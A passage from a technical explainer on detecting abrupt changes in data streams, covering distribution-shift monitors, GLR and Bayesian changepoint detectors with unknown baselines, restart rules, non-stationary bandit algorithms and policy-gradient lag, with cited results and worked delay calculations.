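The new method's main practical weakness is that it uses a lot of memory, because it must keep track of every gambler it has started. Even a fast implementation needed 7.8 gigabytes for 12,000 observations. A computer with 32 gigabytes could handle only about 20,000 in one run, and a busy model might receive that many in minutes.

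The monitor can also miss changes that leave the average rank unchanged, such as scores spreading out equally in both directions. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, add a test for scores shifting between the center and the tails of the distribution. Their monitors outperformed the conditional martingale on simulated and real data. They also prove that the size of the reference set limits the detection power of any monitor that makes no assumptions about the distribution of normal scores.

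A monitor with a fixed reference set can't use a long quiet period to improve its estimate of what is normal. This was a disadvantage when Liu, Prinster and Orabona cut the reference set to 100 photographs. After short clean periods, up to about 1,000 photographs, an older method that adds every new score to its reference pool detected the change faster than theirs, because the extra clean scores made its ranks more accurate.

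## A detector that must first learn what normal looks like

CUSUM starts with an exact description of the old regime, and the monitor of a deployed model starts with a fixed reference set. Many programs have neither, such as one that calls a new service and has to estimate the normal success rate from its own calls. A longer stable period gives it a better estimate, so old evidence can shorten the delay between the change and the alarm.

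### What a longer baseline is worth

Suppose the program also records how long each call takes. The times are normally distributed with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation σ, and after the change point the mean rises by Δ. If the program knew the old mean, each new observation would add d = Δ²/(2σ²) nats of evidence on average, which is the KL divergence between the two normal distributions. Because it doesn't know the old mean, it can only compare the average time before a suspected change with the average after it.

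The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) does this by comparing two explanations of the whole record. One explanation has a single mean throughout, and the other has one mean before some date and another mean after it. Each uses the means that fit the data best. Huang and Veeravalli show that the resulting evidence depends only on how far the old average and the new average lie from the overall average. After n₀ old observations and m new ones, the overall average lies about mΔ/(n₀ + m) from the old mean and n₀Δ/(n₀ + m) from the new one. Adding up the evidence from both parts gives

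evidence ≈ d × n₀m / (n₀ + m)

This leaves out random noise, which adds about half a nat on average for any one date. When n₀ is much larger than m, the evidence is close to dm, which is what it would be if the old mean were known. When m is much larger than n₀, the evidence levels off at dn₀, because more new observations can't improve the estimate of the old mean.

If the alarm sounds at a threshold of b nats, solving for m gives

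delay ≈ b × n₀ / (n₀d − b)

For a rise of half a standard deviation, d is 0.125. With a threshold of 5 nats, the delays are:

| Observations before the change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| 50 | 200 |
| 100 | 67 |
| 300 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 42 |
| Old mean known exactly | 40 |

If the stable period n₀ is no longer than b/d, which is 40 observations here, the expected evidence never reaches the threshold. After a stable period of 30 observations, it levels off at 3.75 nats, so only random variation in the data can trigger the alarm. Meanwhile, the overall average moves toward the new mean, and the detector may end up treating the new regime as normal.

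The same formula can be written as

1/delay = 1/(delay with a known baseline) − 1/n₀

When the stable period is ten times as long as the known-baseline delay, detection therefore takes only 11% longer than it would with a known baseline. Detecting a large change requires very little baseline data. A rise of two standard deviations would take 2.5 observations to detect with a known mean and 2.6 after a stable period of 50 observations.

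Pollak and Siegmund (1991), in *Sequential Detection of a Change in a Normal Mean*, also expressed the delay in terms of the simpler case with a known initial mean, and used theory and simulations to advise on the size of the training sample. Huang and Veeravalli prove an upper bound on the GLR's delay that has the same form as the formula above, except that four times the threshold replaces b. Their guarantee is very conservative. For a rise of one standard deviation, a monitoring period of 5,000 observations and a 1% limit on false alarms, it requires a stable period of at least about 570 observations. In their simulations, the delays were far below the bound.

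The delay keeps falling as the stable period lengthens only if the threshold stays fixed, but the threshold has to rise under a lifetime limit on false alarms. With a threshold of ln(n₀/α) and α = 0.01, the delay for a rise of half a standard deviation would be about 280 observations after a stable period of 100, and 101 after 1,000. It would then grow to 112 after 10,000 and 129 after 100,000. The delay falls at first because the improving baseline matters more than the rising threshold, and it grows once the baseline is accurate because only the threshold still affects it.

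### Delays in simulations

*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) presents a detector for success-or-failure data that uses Fisher's exact test and needs neither the old rate nor the new one. Suppose three of the last ten calls failed, and all three were among the last four. If the failure rate never changed, every set of three calls was equally likely to contain the failures. Only 4 of the 120 possible sets lie within the last four calls, so the chance of this pattern is 1 in 30 whatever the failure rate.

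The detector repeats the test for every possible change date and raises an alarm if the strongest result passes a threshold. It doesn't need to store the whole record, because the test uses only the number of calls and the number of failures from the older part.

Ross and colleagues set the ARL to at least about 500 and simulated 20,000 sequences for each case. They compared their detector with a CUSUM designed for the exact rates before and after the change. The second and third rows match the running example's drops to 60% and 20%.

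| Rise in failure rate | Mean delay, change after 50 | Mean delay, change after 300 | CUSUM with both rates known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 163.2 | 55.6 | about 44 |
| 20% to 40% | 63.0 | 28.2 | about 26 |
| 20% to 80% | 7.9 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| 10% to 90% | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The longer stable period cuts the delay by about two-thirds for the smallest change but by less than one observation for the two largest, because 50 observations are enough to show that a failure rate of 80% or 90% is abnormal.

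The formula for a normal mean predicts some of these delays well, even though the data aren't normal. With CUSUM's delay as the known-baseline delay, it predicts 28 observations for the rise from 20% to 40% after a stable period of 300, almost exactly what the simulation found. For the rise from 10% to 20% after a stable period of 50, it predicts about 370, more than twice the simulated delay. Fifty observations are barely more than the minimum of 44 for that rise, so many alarms probably come from lucky runs of data, which the formula doesn't account for.

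A detector given the wrong baseline can perform worse than one given no baseline. Ross and colleagues also tested a CUSUM designed for failure rates 10 percentage points too high, both before and after the change. When the failure rate rose from 10% to 20% after 50 observations, its mean delay was 497 observations. This CUSUM treated 20% as normal, so the data matched its baseline after the change, and its "detections" were false alarms occurring at their usual rate.

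Estimating more unknowns makes an early change even harder to detect. Ross (2013), in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, simulated normally distributed data with unknown mean and standard deviation, again with an ARL of about 500. A rise of one standard deviation took 63.8 observations to detect on average after a stable period of 25 observations, but 17.5 after a stable period of 100. A rise of half a standard deviation took 335.4 observations after the shorter period and 106.6 after the longer one. The delay of 335.4 is about two-thirds of the average wait for a false alarm.

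A recent change also leaves only a short stretch of data after it, and Ross found that an earlier version of the test gave inflated results when one side of the split had fewer than five observations. This forced the threshold up, which slowed the detection of every change. Correcting the inflation cut the delay in detecting the rise of one standard deviation from 75.7 to 63.8 observations after the shorter stable period, and from 18.5 to 17.5 after the longer one. Ignoring such short stretches would not have been a good solution, because a detector needs them to react quickly.

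### Tracking the length of the current run

A Bayesian learner can also handle an unknown baseline if its hypotheses include the possibility that the old regime has ended. Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu developed a method for this, and Ryan Adams and David MacKay developed it independently in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. The method tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change point. The learner doesn't know the run length, so it keeps a probability for every possible value.

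Each run length comes with its own forecast, based only on the data in that run. For the service, a suitable forecast of success is the smoothed rate (successes + 1) / (calls + 2), and a run with no data predicts success with probability 1/2. After each call, every run either grows by one or ends:

probability of run length r + 1 ∝ (1 − h) × old probability of r × probability that run r gave the latest result

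probability of run length 0 ∝ h × the sum, over all r, of old probability of r × probability that run r gave the latest result

The learner then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Under this convention, the old run still predicts the latest result, and a new run makes its first prediction for the next call. With a constant hazard rate h, every new run starts with probability h.

Suppose the service has succeeded 98 times in a row and then starts to fail. For simplicity, suppose the program is given the start of the run of successes, and let h = 0.01. Under the old run, the first failure has a probability of 1/100. Since no other run exists yet, this failure leaves a 99% probability that the old run continues and a 1% probability that it has just ended.

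The old run now contains one failure, so it gives the second failure a probability of 2/101, or about 2%. The new run has no data and gives it 50%. Multiplying by the previous probabilities and by 0.99 gives 0.0194 for the old run and 0.0050 for the new one, with another 0.0002 for a run that starts at the next call. After rescaling, the old run has a probability of 79%. A third failure reduces this to 14%.

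The table compares this with a service that had succeeded only eight times.

| Probability that the old run continues | After 8 successes | After 98 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 99% | 99% |
| 2 failures | 96% | 79% |
| 3 failures | 90% | 14% |
| 4 failures | 80% | 0.8% |

The program abandons the old run sooner when it has a longer record. Eight successes are compatible with a service that often fails, so a few failures after them could belong to the same regime. After 98 successes, several failures in a row are very unlikely unless something has changed.

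A fixed-world learner, which averages its whole history, learns much less from the same calls. After 98 successes and three failures, it gives the next call a 4% chance of failing, while the program that tracks run lengths gives it a 64% chance. Both programs apply Bayes' rule to the same 101 results. But the fixed-world learner has no hypothesis in which the service was reliable and then broke, so the long run of successes can only count toward a high permanent success rate.

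The other program uses the 98 successes to learn what the old regime would look like if it continued. As with the switch prior, the successes don't favor "still working" over "just broken". They make a failure stronger evidence that the old regime has ended, which is why the delay doesn't follow the proportional law.

Each observation adds another run length to track, so the computation per observation keeps growing. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding run lengths with negligible probability, which reduces the average computation but doesn't guarantee a limit on it. Mellor and Shapiro, in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), instead use Fearnhead and Liu's method, which keeps a random sample of run lengths and caps the sample's size.

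The prior for a new regime can strongly affect whether and how quickly a Bayesian method detects a change. If the prior covers a huge range of values, it predicts the first observations of a new run badly, so the new run is slow to become more probable than the old one. Ross tested this with waiting times whose rate tripled after 50 observations. Under the vaguest prior, the Bayesian method never detected the change. With a less vague but still very flat prior, the alarm came about 12 observations later than with a prior that favored values near the true rates, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%. When the prior matched the true rates well, the Bayesian method could detect the change faster than a GLR-type test and with fewer false alarms. The danger is smaller for success rates, because even a flat prior covers only the range from 0 to 1.

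### Restarting after an alarm

*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (Alami, Maillard and Feraud, 2020) points out that the original method only assigns probabilities to run lengths and doesn't declare that a change has happened. The method's delay is also hard to analyze, because the starting weight of each new run is a sum over every possible history of earlier changes, and the number of histories grows exponentially.

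This version simplifies the starting weight and adds an alarm. It compares the oldest forecaster, which has run since the last restart, with each one that started later. A later forecaster's starting weight is the oldest one's weight at that time, multiplied by a small number η. If a later forecaster outweighs the oldest, the detector sounds the alarm, deletes all its forecasters and starts again. The alarm therefore sounds when the evidence for a break at some date exceeds ln(1/η) nats.

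This evidence is easy to calculate. With the smoothed success rate, a forecaster's total penalty over n calls with k successes is

ln [(n + 1) × the number of ways to arrange k successes among n calls]

The evidence for a break is the penalty for treating the whole record as one run, minus the sum of the penalties for the parts before and after the break. Suppose 80% of calls succeed before the break, and two of the next ten succeed after it. The table lists the evidence from those ten calls beside the threshold for η = 1/n, the setting that Alami and colleagues recommend.

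| Calls before the break | Evidence for a break, in nats | Threshold for η = 1/n, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 7.1 | 11.5 |

The same ten calls trigger an alarm after 100 or 1,000 earlier calls, but not after 10 or 100,000. With only ten earlier calls, the baseline is too uncertain. After 100,000 the baseline is nearly perfect, but the threshold, which grows with the logarithm of the record's length, has passed the roughly 7.1 nats of evidence that the ten calls can provide at most.

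Alami and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first says that if η is small enough, the probability of any false alarm before the change is at most δ. The second says that if η is not too small, then with probability at least 1 − δ the delay is at most about

B × n₀ / (n₀g − B), where B is ln(1/η) plus some further logarithmic terms, and g = 2(Δ − C)²

Here Δ is the change in the success rate and C is an allowance for sampling error. The formula is the same as for a normal mean, with B as the threshold and g as the evidence per observation.

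A longer stable period (a larger n₀) lowers the limit on the delay by bringing the fraction closer to B/g and by reducing C. But it also increases B, which grows with the logarithm of n₀ and raises the limit. If n₀ is too small for a given change, the formula gives no finite limit, so the guarantee covers only changes above a minimum size.

However, the condition for the false-alarm guarantee always requires a smaller η than the recommended 1/n, although Alami and colleagues write that 1/n meets the conditions of both theorems. With 1,000 calls before the break and δ = 0.01, the condition requires a threshold of about 23 nats instead of 7. Detecting a drop to 20% would then take about 30 calls instead of about 10.

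A lower bound on the delay points to the same problem. Tze Leung Lai and Haipeng Xing studied detection with both regimes unknown in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When the Pre- and Post-Change Parameters are Unknown* (2010). In the form that Alami and colleagues give, their bound says that if the probability of a false alarm before the change is at most δ, then

mean delay ≥ about ln(1/δ) / D(new‖old)

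The bound applies as δ approaches zero and the stable period becomes much longer than ln(1/δ). It has the same form as the bounds for detectors that know the old regime, so a long enough stable period makes up, to leading order, for not knowing the baseline.

With η = 1/n, the delay formula of Alami and colleagues would fall below this bound for very small δ, which is impossible for any detector that keeps its false-alarm probability at δ. With a value of η that satisfies their theorem, the threshold contains at least 2 ln(1/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). Their proof also replaces the KL divergence with the smaller quantity 2Δ². The proven delay is therefore about 2.3 times the Lai–Xing bound for the drop to 20% and 2.6 times for the drop to 60%. It grows at the optimal rate in ln(1/δ), but with a larger constant than the optimal one.

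The restarted detector was slightly faster than the original method in simulations with η = 1/n, which covered 2,500 combinations of change size and stable period (10 to 1,000 observations). It was also slightly faster than a recent GLR test and detected some small changes that the GLR test missed. But the GLR test had a 1% limit on false alarms and the restarted detector had no such limit, so a looser threshold may explain part of the restarted detector's advantage.

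Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, extend the detector to observations with more than two possible outcomes and derive a delay of the same order. They also recommend η = 1/n, but their condition on false alarms is again stricter than that.

Because the detector restarts after each alarm, a false alarm does more harm than wasting a check. If one occurs after 1,000 healthy calls, the detector discards a good estimate of the normal success rate and has to learn it again. It may then miss a small drop soon afterwards, even though the service had worked normally for more than 1,000 calls. The detector therefore benefits only from the stable period since its last alarm, which can be much shorter than the time since the last real change.

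## A gambler choosing between options: bandit algorithms after one change

The learners described so far receive the same observations whatever they decide. In the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, what a learner observes depends on what it chooses. In each of T rounds, it picks one of K options and sees only the reward from that option. For example, a program that calls its main service learns nothing about the backup. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the option that is best at the time.

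In a fixed world, a good algorithm soon settles on the best option and tries the others less and less often. When the world changes, trying the other options so rarely adds a new source of detection delay.

### Two reasons for a slow switch

Suppose the main service succeeds 80% of the time and the backup 50%, and the program has settled on the main one. If the main service's success rate drops to 20%, the program encounters failures right away because it calls that service in almost every round. But if it averages its whole history, it needs about as many calls after the drop as it made before it to bring the average down to 50%. The delay is therefore proportional to the length of the history, as it is for the fixed-world learner. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, call this mechanism belief inertia.

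Suppose instead that the main service stays at 80% and the backup improves to 95%. The program rarely calls the backup, so it gets little evidence of the improvement. Even an alarm tuned to the backup's exact success rates before and after the change, and averaging one false alarm per 10,000 backup calls, would need about 19 calls to the backup to detect the improvement. If the program calls the backup once every 20 rounds, that takes about 370 rounds. Discarding old data doesn't fix this delay, because it comes from infrequent sampling.

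Any algorithm that does well when the options never change rarely tries the worse ones. One of those could become the best and then change back between samples without the algorithm noticing. A theorem by Aurélien Garivier and Eric Moulines, described in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019), puts a lower bound on the resulting regret. If an algorithm has regret R on a problem without changes, then on some similar problem with at most two changes its regret is at least a constant times T/R.

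The best algorithms for unchanging problems have regret that grows only as ln T, so a change can raise their regret to the order of T/ln T. An algorithm that keeps its regret near √T on every changing problem cannot also achieve logarithmic regret on the easy, unchanging ones.

The two causes often act together. Old rewards determine which option looks best, and that ranking determines which options the algorithm neglects.

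### What one change can do

For each of three standard algorithms, Mendelson and Tadmor construct a problem in which a single change causes a large loss of reward. All rewards are deterministic and lie between 0 and 1.

Explore-then-commit tries each option m times and then picks the one with the highest average for all remaining rounds. Suppose there are two options, m = 10, and the rewards are 0 for option A and 1 for option B during the first 20 rounds, then the reverse from round 21. The algorithm commits to B at round 21 and never tries A again, so its detection delay is infinite. Over 1,000 rounds it loses 990, with 10 lost while exploring and 980 afterwards. In general, with K options and T rounds, it loses T − m, which is at least (1 − 1/K)T.

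The ε-greedy algorithm first tries each option once. In every later round, it picks an option at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest average payoff so far, so it never stops exploring. In Mendelson and Tadmor's example, option A always pays 1/2, while option B pays 0 for roughly the first half of the run and 1 after that.

Suppose the algorithm collected B zeros from a rejected option before the change and has collected y ones from it since. The option's average is now y/(B + y), which reaches 1/2 only when the option has as many new samples as old ones (y = B). Until then, the algorithm samples the option only when it explores.

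More exploration doesn't help, because it also produces more zeros before the change. With two options and 1,000 rounds before the change:

| Exploration rate ε | Zeros from B before the change | Rounds between samples of B | Expected delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 51 | 20 | about 1,020 |
| 0.4 | about 201 | 5 | about 1,005 |

At either rate, the delay is about as long as the stable period. If B improved only to 0.6, it would need five new samples for every old one, and the delay would be about five times the stable period.

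To turn this into a bound on regret, Mendelson and Tadmor compare two equally long stretches, one before the change and one after. The number of exploratory samples of B has the same distribution in both, so the chance that the second stretch contains no more of them than the first is at least one-half. When that happens, the algorithm still has not recovered by the end of the second stretch. Each stretch covers about half the run, and each round spent on A adds 1/2 to the regret, so the expected loss is about T/8. A high ε reduces this loss, but the extra exploration adds at least as much regret as it removes. The regret is therefore at least T/8 for every value of ε.

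### How a mediocre option can keep the lead

The third algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), explores more deliberately. It gives each option an index and picks the option with the highest one:

index = average reward + √(2 ln T / number of times picked)

The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the algorithm learns more about an option. An option that looks bad can still have the highest index if the algorithm has hardly tried it.

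Take two options and 1,000 rounds, and let both options pay nothing for the first 190 rounds. The averages stay at zero, so the algorithm always picks whichever option it has tried less, and by round 191 it has picked each of them 95 times. From that round on, A pays 0.38 and B pays 1. The indices are tied, so the algorithm chooses at random. If it picks B, it stays with B and loses nothing. If it picks A, the indices develop as follows:

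| Picks of A since the change | A's average | A's bonus | A's index | B's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.379 | 0.383 | 0.381 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.363 | 0.399 | 0.381 |
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.461 | 0.381 |
| 809 | 0.340 | 0.124 | 0.464 | 0.381 |

At first, each pick of A raises its average by more than it lowers its bonus. After about 280 picks, A's index starts to fall, but it remains well above B's, which stays constant. The algorithm never tries B again and loses 0.62 in each of the last 810 rounds, or about 502 in total. Averaged over the coin toss, the loss is about 251.

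The stable period causes this by shrinking B's bonus. If B had been picked only once, its bonus would be 3.7, and the algorithm would soon return to it. After 95 picks the bonus is only 0.381, which a reward of 0.38 from A is enough to beat. A longer stable period would lower the bonus further. After 800 stable rounds, a reward of only about 0.19 from A would keep it in the lead to the end, although fewer rounds would remain in which to lose reward.

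Mendelson and Tadmor prove that, for a suitable change date and lower reward, UCB's regret exceeds 0.3(1 − 1/K)T whenever T is greater than 32K ln T. The same bound holds for the version of UCB that isn't given T in advance. In that version, the bonus of a neglected option slowly rises, so the algorithm would eventually try B again, but in these examples the run ends first.

### How far the worst case carries over

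These results show that one change can cause a loss proportional to the length of the run, but not that it usually does, because the change in each example is tailored to the algorithm. Explore-then-commit, for instance, loses the most if the change comes right after it stops exploring.

The UCB example is especially sensitive to its assumptions. If A paid 0.25 instead of 0.38, the algorithm would try B after 250 rounds and stay with it, and if A paid 0.2, it would do so after only 21. The example also depends on an exact tie, which random rewards would normally break. The ε-greedy example is less sensitive because it depends only on how slowly an average moves, which moderate noise would not change much.

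Regret is also different from delay. In the ε-greedy example, each round of delay adds about 1/2 to the regret, so a large regret implies a long delay. But if the new best option were only slightly better than the old one, an algorithm could miss the change for thousands of rounds and add little regret.

Besson and colleagues simulated less contrived problems, with three options, random rewards and four evenly spaced changes. They lengthened the run without altering the size of the changes. One algorithm, klUCB, is a refined version of UCB that keeps its full history. In the problem where one option changed at a time, its regret was 270 over 5,000 rounds, 515 over 10,000, 998 over 20,000 and 4,769 over 100,000, or about 5% of the number of rounds each time. The loss per change therefore grew almost in proportion to the length of the regimes, as belief inertia predicts, but it was far below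 the worst case for UCB.

### Forgetting on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to discard all data at fixed intervals. An algorithm that restarts every T/d rounds has to learn which option is best d times. Mendelson and Tadmor show in an earlier version of their paper that its worst-case regret is therefore at least √(KdT)/20, even if nothing ever changes.

With two options and 100,000 rounds, running in ten blocks instead of one raises this minimum from about 22 to about 71. But a single change can then cause losses only within its own block, so the loss that Mendelson and Tadmor's construction forces on ε-greedy falls from 12,500 to 1,250. If every block contains a badly timed change, however, the regret is again proportional to T despite the restarts.

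When a bandit algorithm restarts d times over T rounds, the regret from a change is proportional to 1/d and the regret from relearning is proportional to √d. Total regret is lowest when d grows as the cube root of T, and it then grows as T^(2/3).

A gentler approach is to forget continuously. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyzes two versions of UCB that do this. Sliding-window UCB uses only rewards from the last τ rounds, and discounted UCB gives each reward less weight as it ages. With a window, belief inertia can last at most about τ rounds after a change, because by then the window contains no rewards from before the change. Once the stable period is longer than the window, extending it further does not increase the delay.

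Garivier and Moulines proved that both versions come within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible regret under abrupt changes. That result treats the difference between the best option and the others as fixed while T grows. Mendelson and Tadmor's main theorem allows the difference to shrink, and the picture is then less favorable. However the designer sets the window, some problem with at most one change gives sliding-window UCB a regret of at least

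(1/20) × the smaller of T and (K ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The proof uses one problem to show the loss from short windows and another to show the loss from long ones. With a short window, evidence against the worse options keeps dropping out, so the algorithm has to try them again. Mendelson and Tadmor choose a small difference between the options such that, whenever the algorithm picks the best one, at least 15% of its recent picks must have gone to worse ones. This loss falls as the window gets longer. For long windows, they use the example in which a mediocre option keeps the lead, and the algorithm can't switch away from it until the old zeros start to leave the window. This loss grows in proportion to the window's length.

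For problems with at most one change, an older algorithm called EXP3.S keeps its regret to the order of √(KT ln(KT)). The difference between √T and T^(2/3) growth matters mainly in long runs. If T increases 1,000-fold, √T grows about 32-fold and T^(2/3) grows 100-fold.

### Detecting the change and starting again

An algorithm could instead discard old data only when it has evidence of a change. Besson and colleagues designed GLR-klUCB, which combines klUCB with a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test for each option. When a test detects a change in any option, the standard version discards the data on all options and restarts klUCB, much as the restarted Bayesian detector discards its forecasters.

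This cures belief inertia but not infrequent sampling, since a detector can't find a change in an option that nobody tries. GLR-klUCB therefore also tries every option at regular intervals, however bad it looks. The guaranteed delay is roughly

delay in rounds ≈ (samples needed to detect the change) × (rounds between forced samples)

The first factor is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the change, and grows only with the logarithm of the stable period's length. The second factor depends on how much regret the designer will accept from trying bad options. Besson and colleagues use a forced-sampling rate of about √(ln T / T), where T is the planned length of the run, so forced samples are rarer in longer runs. The guaranteed delay therefore grows with T, even if the change comes early.

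The guarantee can be too weak to use. With three options and 20,000 rounds, GLR-klUCB at first tries each option at least once every 78 rounds. For a change of 0.3, the formula gives a delay of about 62,000 rounds, about three times the length of the run. The proof also requires changes to be at least twice this delay apart. In practice the algorithm does much better, partly because its detectors also use the samples from rounds in which klUCB selects the option.

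These are the average total losses in Besson and colleagues' two test problems, each with three options and four changes:

| Algorithm | One option changes, 5,000 rounds | One option changes, 100,000 rounds | All options change, 5,000 rounds | All options change, 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| klUCB, full history | 270 | 4,769 | 162 | 2,425 |
| klUCB with a sliding window | 186 | 1,269 | 182 | 1,258 |
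| GLR-klUCB | 199 | 1,420 | 209 | 989 |
| klUCB told when to restart | 59 | 114 | 65 | 127 |

In the longer runs, forgetting and detection cut the loss by 48% to 73%. The sliding window did slightly better when one option changed at a time, but its designer had to know the number of changes to set the window, which GLR-klUCB didn't require. In the longer run with single changes, GLR-klUCB restarted 2.8 times on average, so it missed some of the four changes. When all options changed together, it restarted exactly four times.

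The full-history algorithm did best in the short experiment where all options changed. It also beat GLR-klUCB on a large set of randomly generated problems of 20,000 rounds each, with an average loss of 515 versus 611. Some of the changes in these problems probably never affected which option was best, so forced exploration reduced reward without any benefit. When Besson and colleagues cut forced exploration to a tenth of the recommended amount, GLR-klUCB's average loss fell to 252.

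A stronger guarantee doesn't ensure better performance either. AdSwitch, an earlier algorithm, has near-optimal guaranteed regret without any condition on the size or spacing of changes. In the 5,000-round test with single changes it lost 1,339, five times as much as klUCB, which ignores changes altogether. (AdSwitch needs so much computation that Besson and colleagues had to simplify it.)

### How much regret is unavoidable

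Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, prove that for any algorithm there is a problem with at most Γ changes on which its regret is at least

(σ/27) × √((K − 1)(Γ + 1)T)

where σ describes how noisy the rewards are. For a given number of options, the minimum grows with √(ΓT), and several algorithms come within a logarithmic factor of it.

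The bound measures the reward lost while learning which option is best after each change, not how hard the changes are to detect. The proof averages over problems that all change on the same dates, so the bound also applies to an algorithm that knows the dates in advance. Huang and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty is reacting to changes at unknown times, and that bounds of this kind may not capture it.

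They also separate the bandit algorithm from the change detector in methods like GLR-klUCB, so a designer can combine any suitable algorithm with any suitable detector. Their version restarts everything after any detected change without first checking whether the best option has changed, because checking would take about as long as learning from scratch.

An earlier general-purpose method, MASTER, looks for changes by checking whether an algorithm's losses exceed what its guarantee allows in an unchanging environment. Huang and colleagues report that this test can't trigger in runs shorter than 143 billion rounds. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) add that the published proof of MASTER's guarantee contains an error.

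Gerogiannis and colleagues extend the modular approach to nine kinds of bandit problem and, unusually for this field, measure the detection delay. In one experiment, the reward of each of 100 options depended on ten hidden numbers, so the detector had to monitor only a small set of options. They compared forced sampling in a fixed order with a rule that favors the options showing the most evidence of change.

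| | Regimes of about 5,700 rounds | Regimes of about 63,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, fixed order | 1,624 rounds | 7,482 rounds |
| Mean delay, favoring suspicious options | 1,030 rounds | 3,288 rounds |
| Changes detected, fixed order | 5.1 of 9.3 | 13.1 of 15.7 |
| Changes detected, favoring suspicious options | 6.3 of 9.3 | 13.9 of 15.7 |

Regimes in the second column were 11 times as long, but the delay was only three to five times as long. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stable period, because the total run was also 20 times as long and the algorithm takes forced samples less often in longer runs. The averages also leave out the changes the detector missed. Still, the delays are a much smaller share of the regime than they would be with a full-history average.

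Faster detection did not always reduce regret. In the shorter runs, the new sampling rule cut the mean delay by more than a third, but regret was almost the same as with the fixed order (3,083 against 3,055). In the longer runs, the new rule reduced regret by 13%.

### Changes that are better ignored

Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, show why a learner shouldn't try to detect every change. They study a simpler task than a bandit problem. The learner sees every observation and predicts the current mean, and its loss is the squared error.

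Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the detector needs 9.2 nats of evidence. A shift of size Δ supplies Δ²/2 nats per observation and costs at most about Δ² per observation while the learner misses it:

| Size of the shift | Observations needed | Cost per observation | Total cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 18 | 1 | about 18 |
| 0.1 | about 1,840 | 0.01 | about 18 |

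The small shift takes a hundred times as long to detect, but the total loss during the delay is no larger. If the small shift lasts only 500 observations, ignoring it adds a loss of about 5. A detector sensitive enough to catch it would raise more false alarms, and each would discard a good estimate of the mean.

A missed change can make the next one harder to detect. Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 1, the learner misses the rise, and its record contains equal numbers of observations from the two regimes. Its reference average is 0.5. If the mean falls back to 0, the drop from that average is 0.5 instead of 1, so each observation provides only a quarter of the evidence. The learner may miss this change as well, and the errors can accumulate.

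Gafni and colleagues' algorithm limits this damage. It applies a GLR-type test to the data since its last restart, and restarts when the result passes a threshold that rises slowly with time. A missed change can contaminate the reference for long only if the evidence for it was weak, which limits the contamination. They prove that the algorithm's total loss grows at most with S ln T for S changes, whatever their size or spacing. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, where the loss must grow at least with S ln(T/S).

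Their simulations are consistent with this. In one run with five changes, the algorithm missed the second and third but still detected a later one, and over 5,000 runs the average loss grew in proportion to ln T. On real records of processor use in a group of servers, it lost less than methods using a sliding window or a discounted average.

The case for ignoring small changes is weaker in a bandit problem, because the loss per round is proportional to Δ instead of Δ². If detection takes about 1/Δ² samples, the delay adds about 1/Δ to the total loss, so smaller changes cause more loss until they become too small to detect before the run ends. They reach that size when Δ is around 1/√T, where the loss is about √T. This is why regret in bandit problems grows with the square root of T, while Gafni and colleagues' squared error grows only with its logarithm. But a bandit algorithm can safely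 ignore a change of any size that leaves the best option the same, such as a rejected service getting even worse.

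## Reinforcement-learning agents whose rewards or tasks change

Many reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, keep no record of the rewards from each option, unlike bandit algorithms. Instead, each training update adjusts the parameters of the agent's policy to favor actions that bring more reward. Such an agent has no explicit belief about its environment, but its policy can still lag behind a change for a time proportional to the length of the stable period before it. The detection delay here is the number of training updates from the change until the policy stops favoring the old action.

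### A policy that retraces its path

Suppose the program's policy consists of two numbers, called logits, one for the main service and one for the backup. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by making each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. The main service's logit minus the backup's, z, is then the log-odds of calling the main service.

Policy-gradient training moves each logit in the direction that raises the expected reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact step for a bandit problem:

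change in an action's logit = learning rate × probability of the action × (its expected reward − the policy's average reward)

The delay in the simplest case follows from this formula. The derivation is an illustration, not a finding about trained agents. Let Δ be the amount by which the main service's expected reward exceeds the backup's, let p be the probability of calling the main service, and let t be the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. If the steps are small, the two logits move equally far in opposite directions, so

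dz/dt = 2p(1 − p)Δ

Since p depends only on z, this equation has an exact solution. For a policy that starts indifferent, with z = 0, it is

z + sinh z = Δt, where sinh z = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2

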